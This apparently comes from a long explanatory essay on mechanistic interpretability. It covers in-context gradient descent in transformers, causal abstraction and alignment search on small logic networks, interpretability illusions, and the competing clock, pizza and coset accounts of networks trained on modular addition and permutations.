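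Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two layers of simplified attention can take one Newton step towards inverting a matrix. Newton's method is therefore not too complicated for a transformer, but these proofs don't show that trained networks use it.

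The retrained read-out is also a probe, so later layers may not use the prediction it finds. Changing the estimate during a run would test this. Suppose the estimate is 2.25 and an experimenter sets it to 1. Gradient descent would continue from there, giving 1 + 0.1(15 − 5) = 2. A network that stores M and recomputes w from it would give 2.8125 regardless of the change. The experimenter first has to find the activations that represent the estimate, for example with the learned maps used in interchange interventions.

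### From regression to language models

All these networks were trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that such results show that some transformer weights can imitate gradient descent, but not that a model trained on ordinary text does so. They tested LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on four text classification datasets.

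Shen and colleagues' most useful test was to reorder the examples. Full-batch gradient descent, the closed-form solution and Newton's method use the examples only through the sums X′X and X′y, so order doesn't affect their results. Reordering did change LLaMA's predictions. Some versions of gradient descent process examples one at a time and do depend on order, but LLaMA was more sensitive to it than the two versions they tried. The test can't distinguish between the three regression algorithms, but it is evidence against each of them as an exact account of how LLaMA learns from a prompt.

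Shen and colleagues also trained copies of LLaMA on the same examples by gradient descent and compared the copies' output with that of the original model, which was given the examples in its prompt. The ten most probable next words overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. However, the hypothesis is that a transformer runs gradient descent on some small model encoded in its activations, and nobody knows which part of LLaMA that would be. The researchers tried training all the weights and a few likely subsets, so they may have missed the right one.

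Shen and colleagues also argue that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs key and query weights that are more than 99.99% zeros, while most of LLaMA's are nonzero. This is weaker evidence, because a network could do the same computation with few zero weights if it stored the same quantities along directions that mix many units. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

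### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing the gradient-descent account. For example, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent that compares examples using a similarity function.

Two papers by Katsuyuki Hagiwara from 2026 still call it unclear whether training produces these algorithms. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* and its successor, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, study a tiny transformer with two layers and four numbers per token. It receives 50 noisy points and has to predict the height of the least-squares line at a new input u:

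prediction = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with y. Attention can multiply, but this formula also needs a division by V. Gradient descent avoids the division by taking many small steps. Hagiwara instead uses layer normalisation, a standard component that divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation. If the network makes that standard deviation proportional to V, the component does the division.

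In each study, Hagiwara trained ten networks and checked whether the divisor tracked V. Both times, the correlation was above 0.9 in two of the ten. In the later study, one of those two had the lowest error. In the earlier one, the most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably solved the problem another way. Like the people in Fific's memory experiments, networks trained on the same task may use different methods.

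Here too, you can't tell which method the network uses from its accuracy. The best network in the later study had an average squared error of 0.000058, and four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had 0.000061. Hagiwara doubts that the network uses gradient descent because two layers are probably too few for that many steps, but a larger network might have room for them. Hagiwara also trained the network in an unusual way, using the least-squares answer itself as the target and adding a penalty that favours compact solutions.

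The correlation could also arise without the network using the divisor as Hagiwara proposes. An experimenter could test this by taking the divisor from a prompt with twice the variance and inserting it into the original run. If layer normalisation does the division by V, the slope of the predicted line should halve.

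## Causal tests on small logic networks

To change a regression network's estimate during a run, an experimenter first has to decide which activations hold it. This choice is part of the hypothesis, and if the experimenter has enough freedom in making it, a wrong hypothesis can pass the test. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in networks that compute simple logic functions, because these networks are small enough for a computer to try a large share of the possible explanations.

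### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes precise the idea that a network runs an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. An alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

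τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With symbols coded as 0 or 1, a network adapted from their example has four hidden units:

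h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum a = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and b = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. Later layers compute y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), and the network outputs "yes" if y is zero or less.

On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, only the first pair matches, so y = 0.01 and the answer is "no". Suppose an experimenter replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from an input whose first pair is 1, 0. Then a and b are both 1, y is −1.98, and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm predicts this, because neither pair now counts as matching.

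With 16 possible inputs, there are 16² = 256 ways to choose a base input, which the network runs on, and a source input, which supplies the patched values. The network matches the algorithm on all 256, so its IIA is 100%. Larger networks have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers test a random sample.

### Learning which direction to patch

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Suppose two units hold p + q and p − q. Neither holds p, so patching either unit alone changes both p and q. But the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 isolates p, and an experimenter can patch along it:

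new activations = base + (v·source − v·base)v.

This gives p its value from the source input and leaves q alone.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer and a number of dimensions. DAS rotates the layer's activations, swaps the chosen number of coordinates between two runs, rotates back and lets the network finish. It compares the output with what the algorithm predicts and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. In a network trained on the matching puzzle, no set of individual units matched the two checks, but a rotation revealed directions that matched both.

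### The explanations of one XOR network

XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that each neuron's activations fitted its gate and its inputs. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because they didn't consider gates spread over several neurons.

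They also started from algorithms, taking two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and using IIA to test which neurons could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

In a second XOR network of the same size, one circuit has 24 interpretations. In two of these, the output is "NAND and not NOR", where NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only if both are 0. These two interpretations conflict over which first-layer neuron computes which gate. Both neurons are most active when the inputs are 0, 0 and least active when they are 1, 1, so the gate each one computes depends on the activation level the researcher chooses as the cutoff between 0 and 1.

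| Inputs | Activation of either neuron | Low dividing line: NAND | High dividing line: NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One interpretation splits the first neuron's activations at −0.003 and the second's at 0.693, so the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR. The other splits them at 0.321 and 0.230, which swaps the gates.

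An intervention can distinguish these two. Suppose an experimenter copies the first neuron's activation from a run on 0, 0 into a run on 0, 1. If the neuron computes NAND, its value is 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 1. If it computes NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1 and the output should change to 0.

Interventions reduced the number of possible explanations for this network. Méloux and colleagues found 114,230 interpretations across all its circuits. In a separate search, which counted somewhat different things, they used IIA to test 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed, with 12 alignments in total. All 12 alignments put AND or its negation in the same neuron, and put OR or its negation in one or both of the other two. Two of the four formulas, "NAND and OR" and "not (AND or NOR)", are the same steps with the labels negated, much like doubling first and adding first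 in the toy system. The count of 12 therefore exaggerates the disagreement, but more than one explanation still passed the test.

### Larger networks and more tasks

This problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

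Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced both counts, up to four functions. Adding more functions produced no statistically significant change. The counts probably fell because a network that computes more functions has less spare capacity, so fewer of its neurons can take on a role without disrupting something else. This is some reason to hope that the algorithms in large models, which do many things, are easier to identify than those in the XOR networks.

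Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. It had no significant effect on the alignments. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

All these networks learned functions with two inputs, and the explanations used only logic gates. Nobody can repeat the full enumeration in a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But those last layers were again only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about models with thousands of units per layer.

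### The difficulty of searching for circuits

The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. A network with five neurons in each hidden layer has 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion ways. Méloux and colleagues therefore searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network in this part of the study, so the counts for larger networks are lower bounds.

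Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of circuit search are intractable even for multilayer perceptrons. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This doesn't follow from the number of candidates alone, because a clever method might find the answer without checking them all. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to search. In practice, researchers usually score components one at a time and keep those that matter most. This can find a good circuit, but it doesn't show how many others would have done as well.

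### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

DAS only rotates activations. The definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated maps, as long as they are reversible. The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task then fits any network relies on five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
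3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

The proof is easiest to understand with two coordinates. By the second condition, the activations at a layer identify the input, so the map can encode the input in each of its two new coordinates. The researcher can then interpret the first coordinate as any variable of the algorithm, because the input determines that variable's value.

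On input x, both coordinates hold the code for x. After a patch from input x′, the first holds the code for x′ and the second still holds the code for x. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activations. By the third condition, some activations lead to the output that the algorithm predicts for this patch, and the map uses those. The map therefore determines the answer for each patch, and the network's later layers only turn that answer into an output. This is mimicry, as with serial and parallel memory search, but here it comes from the researcher's own map.

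The fifth condition exists because, in runs without a patch, the map has to return the original activations, so the network must already give the right answer by itself.

The experiments in the same paper go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave it nearly perfect IIA throughout training.

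A model with random weights has learned no procedure for this task, so the map must have supplied it. The same concern applied to the probes in the regression study, and using interventions instead of observation didn't remove it. The map also generalized poorly, with low IIA on test sentences that used names absent from its training data.

### Causal abstraction as an account of implementation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised this problem when they argued that almost any object runs almost any program if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the object's parts must also match those in the program. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a precise version of that reply, and the theorem as a stronger version of the original objection, because the trivial result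 follows even with the causal requirement in place.

They are still inclined to count any such match as an implementation, because it lets an experimenter change one variable while leaving the others alone. They suggest that the theorem could even be good news, since its proof gives a method for controlling any network that solves the task. But they concede that the required manipulations may be too complicated to carry out.

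Geiger and colleagues' own test case shows a drawback of this view. In it, a system for the matching puzzle stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer, which it works out directly from all four symbols. It never checks the second pair separately. A researcher can still define "the second pair matches" as "the two stored values agree", and this is always correct in a normal run. But to set "the first pair matches" to false without disturbing the second pair, the researcher has to change the first value and also rewrite the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues' account counts this system as running the two-check algorithm, although they accept that many people will feel strongly that it doesn't.

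They think this feeling is about generalisation. If a child who compares shapes and faces runs the two-check algorithm, then once the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm should work on arrows. A system that calculates the whole answer at once might have to learn the arrow version from scratch. This seems right, and it means a dispute about definitions can be tested by experiment. It also means a perfect alignment on one set of inputs isn't enough to distinguish the two-check algorithm from its rivals, because they all have one if any map is allowed.

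### Restricting the maps

The alternative is to allow only some maps, usually linear ones, and defend the restriction. One reason for choosing linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it can read a linearly stored quantity directly. Another is that, in a 2025 study cited by Geiger and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle unfamiliar variants of a task. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps was also low before training and rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as expected if the maps were finding something the model had learned.

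But some networks store information nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can record a symbol's position in the size of its activation pattern. The positions are nested like the layers of an onion, so a linear map can't separate them. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large language model stored and used in a nonlinear form, but nearly all the searches had used linear maps and could have missed one.

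The choice of map can also change the findings. On the matching puzzle, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the network had already combined the two checks by then. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect results in all three layers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case. Its researchers lean towards linear maps but say they can't formally justify this. They add that even linear maps sometimes reach a higher IIA than the network's accuracy, so they may also partly learn the task.

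Results with linear maps therefore depend on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly. Under that assumption, a high IIA supports the algorithm. A low IIA could mean that the network runs a different algorithm, or that it stores the variable in a form that linear maps can't find.

### Patching through dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a linear patch can produce the predicted output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies a number. It turns x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs

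0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third unit appears to determine the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it's always zero but would affect the output if it weren't.

Suppose an experimenter patches from x = 5 into x = 1. Patching the third unit gives activations of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the dormant second unit.

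Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the recipient task. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the residual stream and one in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant. They patched along each direction, then repeated the patch without the part of the direction that later weights ignore. In the table, 0% means the patch left the model's preference for the correct name unchanged, and 100% means it removed the preference on average.

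| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect in the MLP layer, as expected if the patch worked through a dormant route. Most of the effect remained in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as a real representation and call the MLP direction an illusion.

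Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, they remove the ignored part from the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remaining direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the third unit would count as an illusion under the test.

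This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and with the direction rescaled, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes. But the direction through the dormant unit then passes too, because removing its ignored part leaves the same direction. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

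There may be no real difference between the two patches. Ordinary runs produce only states of the form (x, 0, x), so neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) ever occurs without a patch. The first looks more natural only if the individual units are the network's real parts, and Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation swaps the two directions. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components stores the information those components exchange, as these patches would suggest.

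Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and in their view, researchers whose patch changes at most 4.2% of its answers have found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too crude a measure, because several components often contribute to the same task, and a patch that halves the model's preference matters even if the answer stays the same. Both points are reasonable. An IIA of 4% would not persuade anyone that the layer holds the variable, but a researcher who measured only the shift in preference might well believe it.

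Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace much of the trouble to how DAS learns. Its usual training objective rewards a direction for pushing the output further, even past where the source input itself would push it. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review, and a learned direction just before the output moves the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input does. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

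Tanyel and Ayvaz also prove that, for small changes, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. So a learned direction that has a larger effect than the entire layer doesn't thereby show that it isolates the variable more cleanly. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state next to every learned result. That comparison would have raised doubts about the MLP direction in GPT-2, where patching the direction gave 46.7% and patching the whole state gave −8%. But it wouldn't have exposed the dormant direction in the copying network, because patching all three units there also changes the output from 1 to 5.

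## Modular addition and permutations

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Small networks learn the task perfectly, and in 2023 a detailed analysis seemed to recover the whole algorithm from one of them. Other researchers have since described very similar networks in at least three other ways.

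### Adding angles

Place the numbers 0 to p − 1 at equal distances around a circle. With w = 2π/p, the number x has the angle wx and the position (cos wx, sin wx). To add two numbers, add their angles. A sum that goes past the starting point wraps round, which takes care of the remainder. A network that stores positions can add the angles with two rules from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
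sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, argued that a one-layer transformer learned to do this for p = 113. In their account, the network works in four steps:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of each input at several frequencies. At frequency k, consecutive numbers are k places apart on the circle.
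2. It combines these with the two rules to get the sine and cosine of the sum.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos kw(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
4. It adds up the results for all frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Take 3 + 5 with p = 7, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The rules give (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1. The scores for each possible answer at frequencies 1 and 2 are:

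| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next best. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer, 1. With p = 113, a single frequency would leave a gap of just 0.0015, which slight noise in the network could reverse.

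### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised them but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly became nearly perfect on the other 70% too, a delayed improvement called grokking. Memorising the training pairs therefore can't explain its final performance.

Of 56 possible frequencies, the network's embeddings (the lists of numbers it looks up for its inputs) substantially used only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. The output weights read ten directions in the MLP's activations, two per frequency. Along each direction, the activations matched a multiple of the sine or cosine of the sum, with 93–98% of the variance explained. This is better evidence than a probe would give, because the researchers took the directions from the network's own weights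 without training anything to find them.

They then removed parts of the computation. The loss in this table measures how little probability the network gives to the right answers, so lower is better. Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73.

| What the researchers kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Everything in those activations except the ten directions | 5.27 |
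| Only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing everything the hypothesized algorithm doesn't use improved the network's performance, a result we would expect from few other algorithms. But another algorithm that produced the same waves at the end would also pass these tests.

### Averaging two points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such a rival in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other gave every token the same fixed attention weight, so its attention layer could add the two inputs' embeddings but couldn't multiply them. Both kinds learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers called the angle-adding algorithm the clock and concluded that the network with fixed attention used a different one, which they called the pizza.

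The pizza algorithm averages the two positions to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies on the same line extended past the centre towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

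Finding the line requires an absolute value, because a midpoint may be on either side of the centre. A network can compute this with two ReLU units, the common kind that outputs zero for any negative input, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The result is a point in the direction of the sum, at the same distance from the centre as the midpoint. The two algorithms therefore give each answer c nearly the same score:

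clock: cos w(a + b − c)
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It gets smaller as the inputs get further apart:

| Pair adding up to 6 | Clock's score for 6 | Pizza's score for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

Two numbers opposite each other on the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives the same result for 0 + 6 and 1 + 7. A network can avoid this problem by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

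A researcher who looked for the sine and cosine of the sum late in either network would find them, up to that factor, and removing the important frequencies would ruin both networks. Tests that tell the two algorithms apart have to use the distance between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on distance. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. Researchers might have taken the 75% as confirmation of the clock algorithm if nobody had thought of the pizza.

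Zhong and colleagues also proposed two metrics for classifying networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to a small change in the first input's embedding and the same change in the second's. It should be close to 1 for a pizza network, which only averages the two embeddings. Distance irrelevance measures the share of the variation in the correct answer's score that remains among input pairs the same distance apart. It should be low for a pizza network, because distance largely determines that score.

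| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention (pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

By these metrics, networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as the researchers varied the networks' width or attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves and used neither algorithm.

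### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all these networks follow one procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders on division by smaller numbers with no common factor. Suppose an answer between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

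This can't work exactly when p is a prime such as 59, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues proposed that the network uses looser groups of numbers instead. With p = 6, a wave of frequency 2 is positive only at 0 and 3, which leave the same remainder when divided by 3. With p = 7, the same wave is positive at 0, 3 and 4, which are close together on the frequency-2 circle but don't all share a remainder. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset.

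The table for 3 + 5 also fits this description. Frequency 1 is positive for the answers 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 is positive for 1, 4 and 5, so the only answer in both groups is 1. The same numbers therefore fit both a network that narrows down the answer by elimination and the account Nanda and colleagues would give, in which waves reinforce each other.

McCracken and colleagues studied far more networks than earlier work had, with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *p*, so each doubling of *p* adds about the same number. The trained networks followed this pattern.

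However, their proof that neurons pick out approximate cosets applies to any neuron that responds in waves. Clock and pizza networks both have such neurons, so finding approximate cosets isn't evidence for one algorithm over the other. McCracken and colleagues don't claim it is. They offer a template that either algorithm can fill in, just as two programs can use the same search method but store the data differently. In their view, earlier researchers disagreed partly because they described the networks at different levels. They place their account at Marr's top level, which covers what a system computes and why. It seems closer to his second level, which covers how the system computes it, since narrowing down the answer group by group is a way of adding, though a loosely specified one.

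### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They took all the neurons in the first MLP layer that share a frequency and studied their combined inputs, before the ReLU step. Each neuron's input has the form

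cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t),

where s and t shift the two waves. The researchers proved that if s equals t in every neuron, the whole group's activity has only two dimensions and records just the sum of the two positions. Across all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc, like the pizza's midpoints. If s and t are unrelated, the activity has four dimensions and records each position separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If the attention layer had already added the angles, as in the clock, the points would form a circle.

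Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, the points formed a disc, and the neurons were most active when the two inputs were close together. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as distinctive of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each kind and found that s and t mostly matched in both kinds.

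This is strong evidence that the published clock network doesn't finish adding the angles in its attention layer, but weaker evidence that the two networks do the same thing afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the clock network to one circle, its accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the inputs, which a pure pizza algorithm can't achieve. An appendix to the 2025 study suggests a possible reason: in networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also carry a wave in the sum of the inputs, as they would in the clock algorithm. To test this, an experimenter could reduce the published clock network to one circle, remove those neurons, and check whether it starts to fail on opposite inputs.

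Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the two older metrics and found that neither always separates the two kinds of network. They conclude that the two kinds are very close under every metric, but their figures for gradient symmetricity don't fit this conclusion well. On their measure of how far apart two distributions are, the two kinds differ by 0.78. That is not small, since the ordinary networks differ by 0.97 from an MLP that simply adds the embeddings.

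Researchers still use the older metrics. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks on addition with p = 31 using many different learning rules. They report distance irrelevance of at least 0.97 for every rule that led to grokking, and conclude that all these networks share the computation Nanda and colleagues described and that none uses the pizza algorithm. They also show why researchers need such a metric, since the clock's waves explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and the pizza's waves explained 81% of the variance in artificial clock scores.

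Sager and colleagues' result is consistent with the disc found in both published networks, because they gave their networks the two inputs side by side, with separate weights for each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had also tested networks with this arrangement and found the torus and high distance irrelevance. High distance irrelevance therefore rules out the pizza algorithm but can't show whether a network adds the angles early or keeps both positions and combines them later.

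Much of this dispute is about the level of description. The remainder account describes how the frequencies work together, the clock and the pizza describe what happens within one frequency, and the disc describes the activity at one point in the network. A single network could fit the remainder account, have a disc in its first layer and finish the computation in more than one way. The disagreement about the algorithm itself is whether networks with ordinary attention multiply the two inputs' sines and cosines or only add them, with the ReLU units doing the rest. Opposite inputs can test this, because the two methods should fail differently on them.

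### Waves for multiplication

Whether a researcher sees an algorithm can also depend on the choice of waves. Earlier researchers who analysed networks trained on modular multiplication found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested an algorithm that was different from the one for addition and less interpretable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they found this mixture because they used waves suited to addition.

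If p is 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, so every number from 1 to 6 appears once. To multiply 2 by 6, we can treat them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents. This gives 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. Multiplication therefore becomes addition on a circle of exponents. When the researchers arranged the numbers in order of their exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and they found that the network worked much like one trained on addition.

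### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a set of objects, such as cards in numbered positions. Doing two permutations in a row has the same effect as a single permutation, which researchers can train a network to predict. The permutations of a given number of cards form a group, meaning any two of them combine into another one and each has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to p − 1 also form a group under modular addition. Unlike in modular addition, the order in which two permutations are combined usually affects the result.

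Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn one general algorithm for all such groups. The algorithm uses representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. For example, if three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

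Here xy means doing y first and then x. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them. For each candidate answer z, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of z and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, a sum called the trace. If z is right, the inverse cancels the product and leaves the identity matrix, which changes nothing and has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

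As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues reported that the network's scores correlated with the traces, that the embeddings seemed to act as a lookup table for the matrices, and that the hidden layer seemed to multiply them. Their ablations also indicated that these parts produced most of the network's performance.

### Shared cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to. A coset is a set of permutations that comes from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the full one. For example, the permutations that leave card 1 where it is form a subgroup, and all the permutations that move card 1 to position 3 form one of its cosets.

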